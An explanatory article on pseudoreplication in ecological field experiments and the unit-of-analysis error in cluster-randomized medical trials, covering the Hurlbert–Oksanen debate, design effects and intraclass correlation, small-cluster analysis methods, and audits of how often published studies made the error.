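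Hurlbert also admitted that the abstract of his 1984 paper had wrongly implied that testing for a treatment effect without replicated treatments is always pseudoreplication. Some such tests are valid. For example, a researcher can give six independent plots six different doses of fertilizer and fit a line through the yields. Although no two plots receive the same dose, their scatter around the line shows how much plots vary for other reasons. If the true relationship is curved, the scatter overstates this variation, and the test becomes more likely to miss a real effect than to find a false one. Hurlbert added that journals and funders should not automatically reject experiments without replicated treatments.

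In *The devil lies in details* (2004), Oksanen replied that the 50% figure applies only when a theory predicts just the direction of an effect. He described an experiment in a large lake, on islands that predatory mammals could not easily reach. The theory predicted that voles would become far more numerous there than on the mainland and destroy the woody plants by grazing in winter, and that herbaceous plants would spread. All of this happened. Oksanen admitted that nobody can randomly assign land to be an island, and that waves, spray and ice could affect the plants and voles there. He thought these could explain some difference from the mainland, but not the changes the theory had predicted.

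Bayes' rule shows how much a specific prediction matters. Suppose a researcher thinks a theory has a 20% chance of being true, and a true theory would produce the predicted result 90% of the time. If a false theory would also produce it half the time, as with a prediction of direction alone, a success raises the theory's probability only to 31%. If a false theory would produce it 2% of the time, the probability rises to 92%. The conclusion depends heavily on the 2%, which has to come from knowledge of how such systems behave when left alone. Oksanen monitored a system before the experiment to learn how much it changed by itself, and went ahead only if the smallest response consistent with his theory was much larger than that.

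He was less persuasive with a story about Galileo dropping two balls from the Tower of Pisa. If Galileo had dropped them 100 times, air resistance would have made the heavier ball land slightly sooner, and a significance test would have supported Aristotle. This is a good reason not to read P values without looking at the effect size, but it doesn't answer Hurlbert's complaint that researchers estimated the random variation from the wrong source.

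Oksanen conceded that ecologists still sometimes designed experiments sloppily, and that the label "pseudoreplication" is fair when they present the results as statistically demonstrated treatment effects. He proposed calling imperfectly designed tests "experimental events". Researchers reporting one should say that statistics have not demonstrated a treatment effect, and let readers judge whether any other explanation is plausible. Hurlbert had already written in 1984 that common sense and biological knowledge should decide such cases. By the end of their debate, the two mainly disagreed about whether a paper may print error bars and P values calculated within a single unit.

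### Schank and Koehnle's simulations

A second attack was on Hurlbert's statistics. In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* (2009), Schank and Koehnle argued that he had misunderstood statistical independence. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which means simulating many experiments by computer to count how often a test gives the right answer. They reported that averaging the samples in each experimental unit, as Hurlbert often advised, reduces a test's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect.

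Hurlbert (2010), in *Pseudoreplication capstone*, replied that a test on the averages gives the same P value for the treatment as a nested analysis of variance, which keeps every sample and allows for the units they came from. (With equal numbers of samples per unit, the nested analysis multiplies both the treatment variance and the error variance by that number, so it cancels out of their ratio.) Averaging can therefore lose power only compared with a test that pools samples from different units. Pooling does add power if the units are identical. With two ponds per treatment and 20 fish from each, the *t* value needed for significance drops from 4.3 to 2.0. But the researcher doesn't know that the ponds are identical, and a preliminary test offers little protection, as the fox and vole example in the previous section showed.

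The critics also argued that two fish from one pond are independent, because measuring one fish reveals nothing about the size of the other. Hurlbert answered that independence depends on the hypothesis. The fish are independent evidence about whether two ponds differ, but not about whether something added to one pond makes fish grow, because all the fish in a pond share its temperature and food.

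The journal published four commentaries, and only one, Coss's *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses* (2009), generally agreed with the critics. It treated Hurlbert's rules as hypotheses that still needed testing. Koehnle and Schank responded in *An Ancient Black Art* (2009) that Hurlbert's advice can lead to problems in design and analysis. Hurlbert then sent a list of 12 errors in their response to them, the other commentators and two statisticians. By his account, Koehnle and Schank saw no error on their part, Coss declined to comment, and the other five found nothing wrong with his corrections. The critics' recommendation of more advanced statistical methods has held up better than their argument about independence.

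### What multilevel models can and can't repair

The methods they had in mind are multilevel models, also called nested or mixed-effects models. Such a model might treat the amount of algae in a jar of pond water as the sum of four parts: the overall average, the effect of the treatment, how much this pond differs from others given the same treatment, and how much this jar differs from others from the same pond. If each treatment has several ponds, the model can estimate how much ponds vary and compare the treatment effect with that variation. It can also handle unequal numbers of samples and many levels.

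*Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn* (Davies and Gray, 2015) describes a study in which Davies and colleagues measured the moisture of heather sampled from small areas within larger ones, on several days, at several sites. Some sites had data from only one season, so nobody could separate the effect of the site from that of the season. The researchers used a multilevel model to estimate how much of the variation arose at each level, and did not try to separate the two effects. A reviewer still accused them of pseudoreplication, which delayed publication by more than 18 months, until the editor brought in a statistician.

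A multilevel model can't separate the effect of the treatment from differences between the ponds when each treatment has only one pond. Suppose the treated pond has 10 units more algae than the untreated one. The treatment may have added 10 units if the ponds were otherwise identical, nothing if the treated pond would have had 10 more anyway, or 15 if it would otherwise have had 5 fewer. All three explanations fit the data equally well, no matter how many jars the researcher fills from each pond.

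Data from other ponds can show how much untreated ponds differ by chance. If a survey of similar untreated ponds found a standard deviation of 4 units, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 5.7. Chance would then produce a gap of 10 or more about 8% of the time, so a gap of 10 is weak evidence of a treatment effect. A gap of 30 would be strong evidence, provided the survey ponds were similar to those in the experiment.

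### How reviewers used the label

Davies and Gray surveyed 103 ecologists, and 58% had faced a research question where they felt pseudoreplication was unavoidable. Half had trouble publishing their research, and 17% never managed to publish it. Among reviewers who had not met the problem in their own work, 59% said they would reject a paper with pseudoreplication or ask for a resubmission, compared with 36% of reviewers who had.

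Davies and Gray concluded that reviewers were applying the concept too dogmatically. Their survey gives this only modest support, because they recruited people through their own contacts, a mailing list and Twitter, and admitted that those with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The 59% also describes no more than 26 people, and the survey can't show how many of the rejected papers deserved rejection. They cite a review of primate communication research in which 39% of the studies contained pseudoreplication, and the researchers could have avoided it in 88% of those.

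The respondents' individual cases are better evidence. One respondent had compared a behaviour found on only one island with behaviour on several others, and a journal rejected the paper because there was only one such island. The study used the design Oksanen recommended, with one treated unit and several controls, and no researcher could have found a second island with the behaviour.

### Claims that one unit can support

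Davies had a similar experience with a 640-hectare farm in southern Scotland, where a fence kept livestock out of about half the land. Davies and a colleague tested whether the vegetation differed between the two sides, using plots close together with the same soil, elevation and direction of slope. One journal rejected the paper for pseudoreplication, and a second delayed it. Yet Davies and the colleague had tested only for a difference between the two sides of this fence, and the plots are genuine replicates for that comparison. They proposed grazing as the likely cause on ecological grounds, and offered the effect of removing livestock elsewhere as a hypothesis for a wider study. Davies and Gray suspect that reviewers would have accepted several small fenced areas on the same farm, although that design would have provided no more evidence about other farms.

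A researcher with one treated unit can use a significance test to support the claim that two places differ. To claim that the treatment caused the difference in this case, she needs an effect much larger than the changes seen in untreated units, appearing when the treatment should produce it, and no plausible rival explanation. Her case is much stronger if she predicted the effect beforehand. She should present the causal claim as a judgement and give her reasons, without attaching a P value.

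How much untreated units differ depends on the outcome measured. Davies and Gray cite a study of neighbouring tropical forest plots, which estimated how often researchers would find a false effect of logging if they treated samples from one plot as replicates. The rate was 0% for the mix of tree species and 69% for the mix of stingless bees. So in such a forest, a difference between a logged and an unlogged plot might be good evidence that logging changed the mix of trees, but almost worthless as evidence that it changed the mix of bees.

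A single farm or lake can disprove a claim about all farms or lakes, or show that something is possible. It can't show the average effect or how often the effect occurs across the population, so the researcher should write "this lake responded" rather than "lakes respond".

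## Why must a trial that randomizes groups be analysed by group?

Many medical researchers made the same mistake as the ecologists, even though they can usually find more than one clinic, school or village to study, while an ecologist may have only one lake. They assigned whole clinics to a treatment, measured the patients, and analysed them as if each had been randomized separately. Methodologists call this the *unit-of-analysis error*. A trial that randomizes 20 medical practices has 20 experimental units, however many patients it enrols.

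### Reasons to randomize groups

Researchers most often say they randomize groups to avoid contamination, which happens when people in the control group receive part of the treatment. *Cluster Unit Randomized Trials*, a teaching chapter from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a trial that promoted breastfeeding in Belarus. A doctor trained in the new approach could hardly avoid using it with mothers in the control group. The researchers therefore matched maternity hospitals in 17 pairs and randomly chose one hospital in each pair for the programme.

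In other trials, the treatment only makes sense for a whole group, or people will only accept it that way. A city-wide campaign against smoking can't be limited to half of the city's residents. Researchers in Indonesia tested vitamin A supplements by randomizing 450 villages, because it was not "politically feasible" to give them to some children in a village and not to others. Moberg and Kramer (2015), in *A brief history of the cluster randomized trial design*, add that trials that randomize groups suit decisions that an authority will make for a group. Such trials can also be cheaper and easier to run. Medical journals published about one a year in the 1960s, seven in 1990 and over 120 in 2008.

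Patients of one practice tend to be alike because they live in the same area, may have chosen their doctor for similar reasons, and may influence each other. This similarity alone doesn't invalidate an ordinary test. Kahan and Morris (2013), in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, explain that researchers can't ignore clustering when the members of a cluster resemble each other in both their outcomes and the treatment they get. Suppose one practice serves a healthy suburb. If researchers randomize its 50 patients one by one, about 25 join each side of the trial, and the suburb's advantage roughly cancels out. If they randomize the practice, all 50 join the same side.

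### From Lindquist to Cornfield

Everet Lindquist, an educational researcher at the University of Iowa, explained the error in a 1940 textbook, which Neil Klar and Allan Donner describe in *The impact of E.F. Lindquist's text* (2004). Lindquist had test scores from 3,646 pupils in 24 schools, and he calculated the precision of the average score once from the pupils and once from the schools. The calculation that ignored schools overstated the precision about fourfold. He concluded that the size of a sample depends on "the number of intact groups" in it.

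Lindquist also described a design that he said researchers had used quite often. Five schools, selected at random, use teaching method A, and five others use method B. The researchers pool the scores of all the pupils under each method and declare the difference significant if it is three times its standard error. If that standard error is only a quarter of its proper size, as the fourfold figure suggests for Lindquist's own schools, a difference three times the calculated standard error is only 0.75 times the correct one. Chance would produce a difference that large about 45% of the time.

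Other educational researchers did not welcome the argument, and some were still debating it 40 years later. Klar and Donner suggest this was because statisticians had not yet worked out methods for correlated observations, and because Lindquist published his ideas in textbooks, where they were easy to miss among the introductory material.

Medical researchers took notice only after the statistician Jerome Cornfield published a three-page paper, *Randomization by group* (Cornfield, 1978). He called it "an exercise in self-deception" to randomize clusters and then analyse the data as if individuals had been randomized. He also identified two separate problems with randomizing groups, according to *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*. Clustering inflates the variance of the results, and a trial with few clusters has few degrees of freedom. According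 to the guide, researchers widely recognize the first problem but often overlook the second.

In 1981, Donner and colleagues published practical rules for choosing a sample size that accounts for the first problem. Donner (1982), in *An empirical study of cluster randomization*, then calculated how much information remains when researchers randomize married couples, general practices or whole counties. The medical statistician Martin Bland later searched for papers on the subject, and every one he found from before 1991 came from Donner's group, although the search missed papers that used older terms. Bland (2004), in *Cluster randomised trials in the medical literature*, recalls that Donner was delighted at a 1998 meeting in Oxford because he had thought nobody else was interested. Bland also admits that he used to ignore clustering, and suspects that many other medical statisticians did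 too.

### The design effect

The first cost follows from a short calculation. Suppose a trial measures blood pressure in *k* practices with *m* patients each. We can write each patient's reading as the overall average, plus the amount by which her practice differs from the average, plus the amount by which she differs from her practice. Let *B* be the variance between practices and *W* the variance between patients of the same practice. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between practices:

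ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*).

It also equals the correlation between two patients picked at random from the same practice.

Now take the average of all *km* readings. It contains only *k* different practice effects, so they contribute *B*/*k* to its variance. It contains *km* separate patient effects, which contribute *W*/(*km*). The variance of the average is therefore

*B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*).

Miller's formula for tests of language models is the same, with tasks in place of practices and attempts in place of patients. If we call the total variance *V*, then *B* is ICC × *V* and *W* is (1 − ICC) × *V*. Substituting these and taking out the common factor gives

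(*V*/(*km*)) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC].

The first part is the variance we would get from *km* independent patients. The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. It grows with *m* because each patient shares her practice's effect with *m* − 1 others. The *effective sample size* is the number of patients divided by the design effect.

In a trial of 20 practices with 50 patients each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 patients provide as much information as about 290 independent ones. A researcher who ignores the practices will underestimate the standard error by a factor of √3.45, or about 1.86. If the treatment does nothing, her test will still find a significant effect about 29% of the time.

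She may hope to make up for this by enrolling more patients from the same practices.

| Patients in each of 20 practices | Total patients | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.45 | 138 |
| 20 | 400 | 1.95 | 205 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5.95 | 336 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 50.95 | 393 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 400 |

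The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of practices divided by the ICC, which is 20/0.05 = 400. At that limit, she would know each practice's average exactly, and the remaining uncertainty would come from having only 20 practices. By an NIH rule of thumb, extra members add little once a cluster has about 1/ICC of them. Here that is 20 patients per practice, which gives about half the maximum effective sample size.

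A small ICC can still matter, because the design effect also depends on the size of the cluster. In Bland's example, an ICC of 0.001 with 500 people per cluster gives a design effect of 1.5. NIH reports ICCs of about 0.01 to 0.05 in primary care and close to 0.001 in trials that randomize whole communities, and says that some investigators ignored clustering because such values looked negligible. Even an ICC of 0.05 means that 95% of the variation is between patients of the same practice. Testing whether the ICC differs significantly from zero doesn't justify ignoring clustering, for the same reason that testing the vole plots didn't justify pooling them.

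Clustering matters little when the clusters are very small. Bland describes a trial of care for terminally ill cancer patients that randomized 554 patients by general practitioner. About 200 practitioners had eligible patients, so most clusters contained only a few. With an ICC of 0.04, which Bland calls typical, three patients per cluster give a design effect of only 1.08. Bland advised on the trial and, for simplicity, didn't mention clustering.

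Researchers can also use the design effect to judge when contamination is the smaller problem. If they randomize patients individually and 30% of the control group take up the treatment anyway, the difference between the two groups shrinks to 70% of its true size. They then need 1/0.7², or about 2.04, times as many patients to detect it. In the trial with 20 practices, randomizing whole practices multiplies the number by at least 3.45. Contamination would have to reach about 46% to require that many patients. NIH points out, however, that a contaminated trial underestimates the treatment's effect on people who actually receive it.

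### Trials with only a few groups

The second disadvantage is that the researcher has to estimate how much practices vary from the practices in her trial. If she has two practices in each arm, the two may happen to be very similar, which makes the estimated standard error much too small. The t test allows for this by requiring a larger difference when there are fewer degrees of freedom. In the simplest trial, the degrees of freedom are the number of practices minus two. With 20 practices, a difference has to be at least 2.10 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and with four practices it has to be at least 4.30.

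The next table combines the two penalties. Each trial has 1,000 patients and an ICC of 0.05, and assigns half of its practices to the treatment. The last column gives the smallest difference between the two groups that would be significant, in standard deviations of the patients' readings.

| Practices | Patients in each | Effective sample size | Standard errors needed | Smallest significant difference |
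|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 74 | 4.30 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 168 | 2.31 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 50 | 290 | 2.10 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 25 | 455 | 2.02 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10 | 690 | 1.98 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.96 | 0.12 |

In the trial with four practices, the design effect alone would raise the smallest significant difference from 0.12 to 0.45 standard deviations. The small number of degrees of freedom raises it further, to 1.00.

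Bland used a simulation to show what happens when researchers ignore clustering in their analysis. Each simulated trial had four clusters of 10 members, two clusters per group, and no treatment effect. The cluster averages varied with a standard deviation of 2, and the members of a cluster varied around its average with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary t test on the 40 individuals was significant at the 5% level in 600 of 1,000 runs, when a valid test would have been significant in about 50. In 502 runs, it was also significant at the 1% level. A t test on the four cluster averages was significant at the 5% level in 53 of the same 1,000 runs.

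Bland calls the simulation "very extreme" because its ICC is 0.8. With an ICC of 0.05 and the same four clusters, the naive test would still give a false positive about 10% of the time, and more often with larger clusters. Researchers do propose trials this small, and Bland had refereed a grant application for one with two clusters in each group.

Some trials have had only one cluster per arm. In 1931, doctors testing a gold compound against tuberculosis divided 24 patients into two matched groups of 12 and tossed a coin once to decide which group got it. Some early trials of heart disease prevention compared one treated community with one control community. NIH calls this design invalid for testing a treatment, for the same reason Hurlbert objected to tests on two ponds. Three or four clusters per arm make a test technically valid, but NIH thinks such a trial will almost surely miss important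 effects.

Researchers often try to recover some precision by pairing similar clusters and randomizing within each pair. If the outcomes of paired clusters have a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the variance of the comparison by 1 − *r*. It also halves the degrees of freedom, because each pair yields only one difference. NIH cites a study that advised against pairing in trials with ten or fewer pairs unless the researchers are confident that *r* is at least 0.2. But *r* is hard to know beforehand. Among the trials NIH lists, it was 0.94 in an HIV prevention trial with six pairs, 0.21 in a large American smoking trial with 11 pairs, and negative in two others.

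### Three ways to analyse the data

The simplest valid method is to calculate one figure for each cluster, such as its average blood pressure or the share of patients who recovered, and run a t test on those figures. If the clusters are the same size, this detects an effect as well as an analysis that keeps every patient, as Hurlbert argued about jars and ponds. If the sizes vary, the method loses some power unless the researcher weights the clusters properly. It also can't adjust for differences between individual patients, such as age.

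Unequal cluster sizes can also change what a trial measures. An average over practices gives a practice with 20 patients as much weight as one with 500, while an average over patients does not. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, warns that the usual estimates can be biased when clusters differ in size and their members would respond very differently. Researchers therefore have to decide whether their claim is about practices or patients. NIH describes a trial in Latin American hospitals that required doctors to get a second opinion before a caesarean section. The researchers randomized hospitals and measured each hospital's rate of caesareans, so their claim was also about hospitals and they had no clustering to adjust for.

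A second method is the mixed-effects model, the kind of multilevel model that ecologists fitted to jars within ponds. It usually assumes that the practice effects follow a normal distribution. Unlike a t test on averages, it can adjust for each patient's age.

The third method calculates *cluster-robust* standard errors, usually as part of generalized estimating equations (GEE). The researcher first fits a model to the individual patients and calculates how far each patient's reading is from the model's prediction. She then adds up these errors within each practice. The errors mostly cancel out if they are unrelated to each other, but they add up to a large total if the whole practice has high blood pressure. The spread of these totals gives the standard error, and the researcher doesn't have to describe exactly how patients in a practice resemble each other.

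The standard versions of the second and third methods need many clusters. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, tested them by simulating 50,000 trials of an ineffective treatment for each combination of settings. With six clusters, mixed-effects models gave a false positive in about 8.5% of trials, and GEE in 18.5%. Even with 70 clusters, the rates were slightly too high, between 5.5% and 6%. The rate for the t test on cluster averages stayed at about 5% throughout.

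Small-sample corrections for both methods enlarge the standard error or reduce the degrees of freedom without changing the estimated effect. Kahan and colleagues found that, with the corrections they tried, both methods had false positive rates below 5.2% even with six clusters. They advise researchers to consider a correction when a trial has a small or medium number of clusters, and note that most sources recommend at least 40 clusters for GEE without one. NIH's chapter sets a lower threshold and describes GEE as reliable with ten or more clusters in each group.

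The corrections can be too weak or too strong when there are few clusters. *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* examined trials in which groups switch to the new treatment at different times. With four clusters, two common corrections improved the confidence intervals, but in one of the models tested the intervals still contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In another model, one of the corrections was so strong that with ten or fewer clusters the test almost never gave a false positive and had too little power.

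Kahan and colleagues then analysed a real trial, TRIGGER, in six ways. TRIGGER compared two policies on blood transfusion for 936 patients with bleeding in the upper gut, and had only six clusters, three for each policy. The ICC was about 0.01. Every method gave an estimate of 0.7 fewer units of blood per patient, on average, under the restrictive policy.

| Analysis | 95% confidence interval for the difference, in units of blood | P value |
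|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the clusters | −1.1 to −0.4 | below 0.001 |
| GEE, no correction | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Mixed-effects model, no correction | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Mixed-effects model, corrected | −1.4 to 0.0 | 0.04 |
| One average per cluster | −1.6 to 0.3 | 0.12 |
| GEE, corrected | −1.8 to 0.4 | 0.15 |

The three appropriate methods in the lower half of the table give different answers about whether the result is significant, even though all three had acceptable error rates in the simulations. Six clusters provide so little information about how much clusters vary that the answer depends on how each method estimates that variation. A researcher who tried all three and reported the lowest P value would again have a false positive rate above 5%, so she should choose her method before she sees the results. The original TRIGGER analysis used one average per cluster.

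### Published results under the right analysis

Some results of an American trial changed when its researchers allowed for clustering. The trial tested whether safety training and a mobile app reduced farmworkers' physical strain from heat. It had six work crews of 8 to 17 people, two from each of three companies. The researchers assigned whole crews to the training or to a comparison group, but analysed the workers without allowing for crews. Webster, Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues (2026) pointed this out in *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis* and asked for the data. The researchers did not share the data, but they repeated one of their analyses with crews included. Two of the three effects that had been significant in their simpler model no longer were.

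Even that may overstate the evidence, because Webster and colleagues could not find out whether the new analysis adjusted the degrees of freedom. The trial was also less randomized than its description suggested. A coin flip decided which crew got the training in two of the companies, but in the third company the first crew to enrol got it, so there were only four possible random assignments. A test that compares the result with what the other three assignments would have shown can't give a P value below 0.25, however many workers are in each crew.

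A better-known case is LA Sprouts, a 12-week programme of gardening, cooking and nutrition lessons, mainly for Latino children in Los Angeles. *LA sprouts randomized controlled nutrition and gardening program reduces obesity* (Gatto, Martinez and colleagues, 2015) appeared in the journal *Obesity*, which later retracted it. The team then published a revised version in another journal, with the same conclusion. The statistician Patrick McKnight told Retraction Watch that the new analysis still did not properly correct for the grouping of the children (*“Strange. Very strange:” Retracted nutrition study reappears in new journal*, 2017). According to ConscienHealth's *Biostatisticians Are Frustrating When Data Are Weak* (2017), the researchers replied that theirs was a pilot study, too small to analyse as randomized clusters. But a trial too small for the valid analysis cannot show that the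 programme works.

Jaimie Davis, one of the LA Sprouts researchers, later led a cluster-randomized trial of a similar programme that ran for a year in Texas schools. In *School-based gardening, cooking and nutrition intervention increased vegetable intake*, Davis, Pérez and colleagues found that the children ate more vegetables but that their body mass index did not fall. Because the two programmes differed, the Texas result doesn't prove that the Los Angeles programme failed, but it doesn't support the claim that such lessons reduce obesity.

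Other conclusions survive the correction. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, published in 1985, researchers randomized 45 areas (parishes and municipalities) but analysed individual women. They said, without presenting data, that the extra variation between areas was negligible. A later analysis that allowed for the areas still found that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer by a statistically significant 30%. Bland thinks the critics of the original analysis were right anyway, and that getting the same answer from a correct analysis is irrelevant. Until somebody did that analysis, readers could not tell whether the Swedish result would hold up or fail as the farmworkers' trial result had.

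## How did ecology and medicine reduce these errors?

Reviewers in both fields began by counting the errors. They identified the experimental unit in each published study they examined and checked whether the researchers had used it in the analysis. These audits suggest that ecologists were making the error much less often within about a decade of Hurlbert's 1984 paper. Medical researchers improved more slowly, and they still ignored the groups in the analysis of about a fifth of recent trials that randomized groups.

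### Audits in ecology

Hurlbert audited 176 field experiments from 156 papers, most of them published in the late 1970s. He drew the experiments from recent issues of selected journals and the reference lists of earlier reviews, so he considered the sample representative but not random. He found pseudoreplication in 48 experiments, which was 27% of the total and 48% of the 101 that used inferential statistics such as significance tests.

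| Subject | Experiments | Used inferential statistics | Contained pseudoreplication | Share of those using statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshwater plankton | 48 | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| Life on the sea bed and shore | 57 | 29 | 18 | 62% |
| Small mammals | 24 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Other topics | 47 | 32 | 13 | 41% |
| All | 176 | 101 | 48 | 48% |

Hurlbert pointed out that pseudoreplication was infrequent where field experiments are easiest, as with plankton, and dominant where they are hardest, as with small mammals. Adding a replicate takes another tank for plankton but another field for small mammals. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the error, though, because a researcher with only one unit per treatment can always leave out the statistical test. Among the plankton experiments, 14 had no replicates and no test, while five were pseudoreplicated. Among the small-mammal experiments, only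 one had no replicates and no test, while 12 were pseudoreplicated.

Hurlbert also asked 11 graduate students to examine about 50 reports each, on subjects ranging from salt-marsh plants to radiation. They found pseudoreplication in 62 of 537 reports. Of the 191 reports that described the design clearly and used inferential statistics, 26% contained the error. Hurlbert's own figure was 48%. He thought the students' figure was lower partly because they included laboratory studies, and partly because vague descriptions hampered them more than him.

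Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, repeated Hurlbert's audit with papers from 1991 and 1992 in seven of the journals he had used. Of 892 articles, 119 reported field experiments that met his criteria, and they initially judged that 29% of these contained pseudoreplication. They then wrote to the researchers concerned and gave them four weeks to reply. After reading the replies, they cleared more than half of the suspected papers, often because the published description had been unclear, which left 14 papers, or 12% of the 119.

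The drop from 48% to 12% probably exaggerates the improvement, because Hurlbert seems to have judged the papers as printed. The fairer comparison may be with the 29% that Heffner and colleagues found before they wrote to anyone, which is still a drop of about two-fifths. Some of Hurlbert's cases involved pooling samples from different replicates, but Heffner and colleagues found no such cases.

Other audits of particular subjects found higher rates. Heffner and colleagues cite a review by Hurlbert and a co-author that found pseudoreplication in 32% of papers from 1986 to 1990 on tiny freshwater animals, no better than the 26% for plankton in his first audit. Davies and Gray cite two later reviews, which found rates of 39% in primate communication, as mentioned earlier, and 68% in research on logging in tropical rainforests. Studying each additional logged forest is very expensive, so the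 high rate there fits Hurlbert's explanation, but the primate researchers could have avoided most of their errors.

### Audits in medicine

Researchers who randomize groups can ignore clustering when they analyze the trial, and also when they plan it, which leads them to recruit too few groups. Donner, Brown and Brasher counted both mistakes in 1990, as did Simpson, Klar and Donner in 1995. Bland lists their figures with those of later reviews, including Eldridge and colleagues' review of primary care trials and Varnell and colleagues' review of the two journals that Simpson's team had searched.

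Four newer reviews cover different kinds of trial. *Impact of CONSORT extension for cluster randomised trials on quality of reporting* (Ivers, Taljaard and colleagues) examines a random sample of 300 trials from the medical database Medline. *A systematic review of cluster randomised trials in residential facilities* (Diaz-Ordaz, Froud and colleagues, 2013) covers trials in care homes for older people. *Statistical analysis of publicly funded cluster randomised controlled trials* (Offorha, Walters and Jacques, 2022) covers trials funded and published by Britain's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR). The newest, *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* (Bi, Copas and Kahan, 2026), examines 73 trials from Medline.

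| Review | Trials | Allowed for clustering in planning | Allowed for clustering in analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donner and colleagues, 1990 | 16, published 1979–1989 | under 20% | under 50% |
| Simpson and colleagues, 1995 | 21 in two public health journals, 1990–1993 | 19% | 57% |
| Eldridge and colleagues, 2004 | 152 in primary care, 1997–2000 | 9% | 59% |
| Varnell and colleagues, 2004 | 60 in the same two journals, 1998–2002 | 20% | 54%, plus 25% in some analyses only |
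| Ivers and colleagues, 2011 | 300 from Medline, 2000–2008 | 60% of the half that reported a calculation | 70% |
| Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2013 | 73 in care homes, up to 2010 | 27% | 74% |
| Offorha and colleagues, 2022 | 86 funded by the NIHR, 1997–2021 | – | 95% of main outcomes |
| Bi and colleagues, 2026 | 73 from Medline, 2023–2024 | – | about 67% |

These percentages don't form a single trend, because the reviewers drew their trials from different sources, but two pairs of reviews are roughly comparable. In the two public health journals, the share of trials that allowed for clustering in planning hardly changed between the early 1990s and about 2000, and the analyses improved only if we count the partly correct ones. In Medline, the share with a suitable analysis was 70% in 2000–2008 and about 67% in 2023–2024. The second figure comes from only 73 trials, so its margin of error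 is about 11 points. Bi and colleagues also couldn't tell how the researchers had analysed another 12% of the trials. The true share may therefore have risen to nearly 80%, or it may have fallen.

Researchers did much better in the leading medical journals. Bland searched five years of the *British Medical Journal* by hand. The only trial that randomized groups in 1983 ignored clustering, as did three of the four in 1993. In 2003 all nine allowed for it. The clusters in the 1983 trial were easy to overlook. Six medical practices tested whether nicotine gum helped smokers to quit, and the patients' treatment depended on the week in which they came, so the trial had 1,938 patients but only 18 clusters, one for each practice in each of three weeks.

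### Naming the error and the papers

Hurlbert thought that experimental design had "an impoverished vocabulary". Statisticians would have called most of the mistakes in his audit problems of randomization, independence or the error term, but each of those phrases covers many situations. The new word "pseudoreplication" made the mistake easier to recognize. More than 600 articles had cited his paper by 1996, and nearly 6,500 by 2015. Almost 70% of the ecologists Davies and Gray surveyed had read it.

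Heffner and colleagues suspected that the paper had caused the improvement, because many papers in their audit cited it and several researchers who had made the error had never read it. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares one discipline before and after one publication, with no other discipline as a control. Textbooks and software may also have improved over the same years.

The term "pseudoreplication" also had side effects. Heffner and colleagues put three papers in a separate category of questionable cases because their authors admitted that they had no replicates, then discussed statistically significant "treatment effects" anyway. Some reviewers used the word to reject sound studies.

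Medical researchers had no such convenient word, and even the design had several names. *Consort 2010 statement* (Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues, 2012) mentions the names "field trials", "community based trials", "group randomised trials" and "place based trials", and recommends "cluster randomised trial" as the standard term. Bland found 18 trials by reading the journal, but a computer search for that kind of phrase found only five of them. According to the James Lind Library, half of the reports of such trials still did not name the design in the title or abstract after a reporting guideline had asked for it.

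Medical statisticians have also criticized individual papers, usually in letters to the journal. One such letter concerned a trial that randomized 24 office spaces to give 66 workers ordinary, standing or treadmill desks. In *Ambiguity in Statistical Analysis Methods and Nonconformity With Prespecified Commitment*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2024) pointed out that it was unclear whether the researchers had allowed for workers sharing a space. Arguello (2024) replied, in *Authors’ Reply*, that nobody had raised the matter during several rounds of review. Such letters may correct one paper at a time, and this exchange suggests that journal reviewers can miss the question.

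### Rejection by editors

Hurlbert expected the quickest results from journal editors, because "nothing educates so well as an editorial rejection". He thought that if editors routinely checked for a few common errors, the ecological literature would improve greatly within a year or two. He wanted them to insist on a diagram of the experiment's layout, or a description good enough for a reader to draw one, and to forbid significance tests that don't fit the design. He also wanted them to welcome good papers without any tests. He believed that authors often found it easier to publish a paper with a wrong analysis than one with no analysis.

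Eight years later, one in eight papers in the follow-up audit still contained the error, so progress was slower than he had hoped. The audits also don't show how many faulty papers editors rejected. The best evidence that enforcement helped comes from the *British Medical Journal*, which had fairly strict statistical refereeing and had published a series of short articles on clustering. Bland concluded that "perhaps statistician pressure works". Only one of the trials he found cited any of those articles, and the journal's statistical checklist didn't mention clusters, so the referees may have mattered more than the written advice.

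### Sample-size formulas and published ICCs

Statisticians also gave researchers formulas for calculating how many patients a cluster-randomized trial needs. The simplest multiplies the number needed under individual randomization by the design effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, a trial that randomizes individuals needs about 500 patients. If the trial instead randomizes practices, with 50 patients from each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so it needs about 1,800 patients in 36 practices. If researchers forget to multiply and recruit 500 patients in ten practices, a valid analysis will have only about a one in four chance of detecting the difference.

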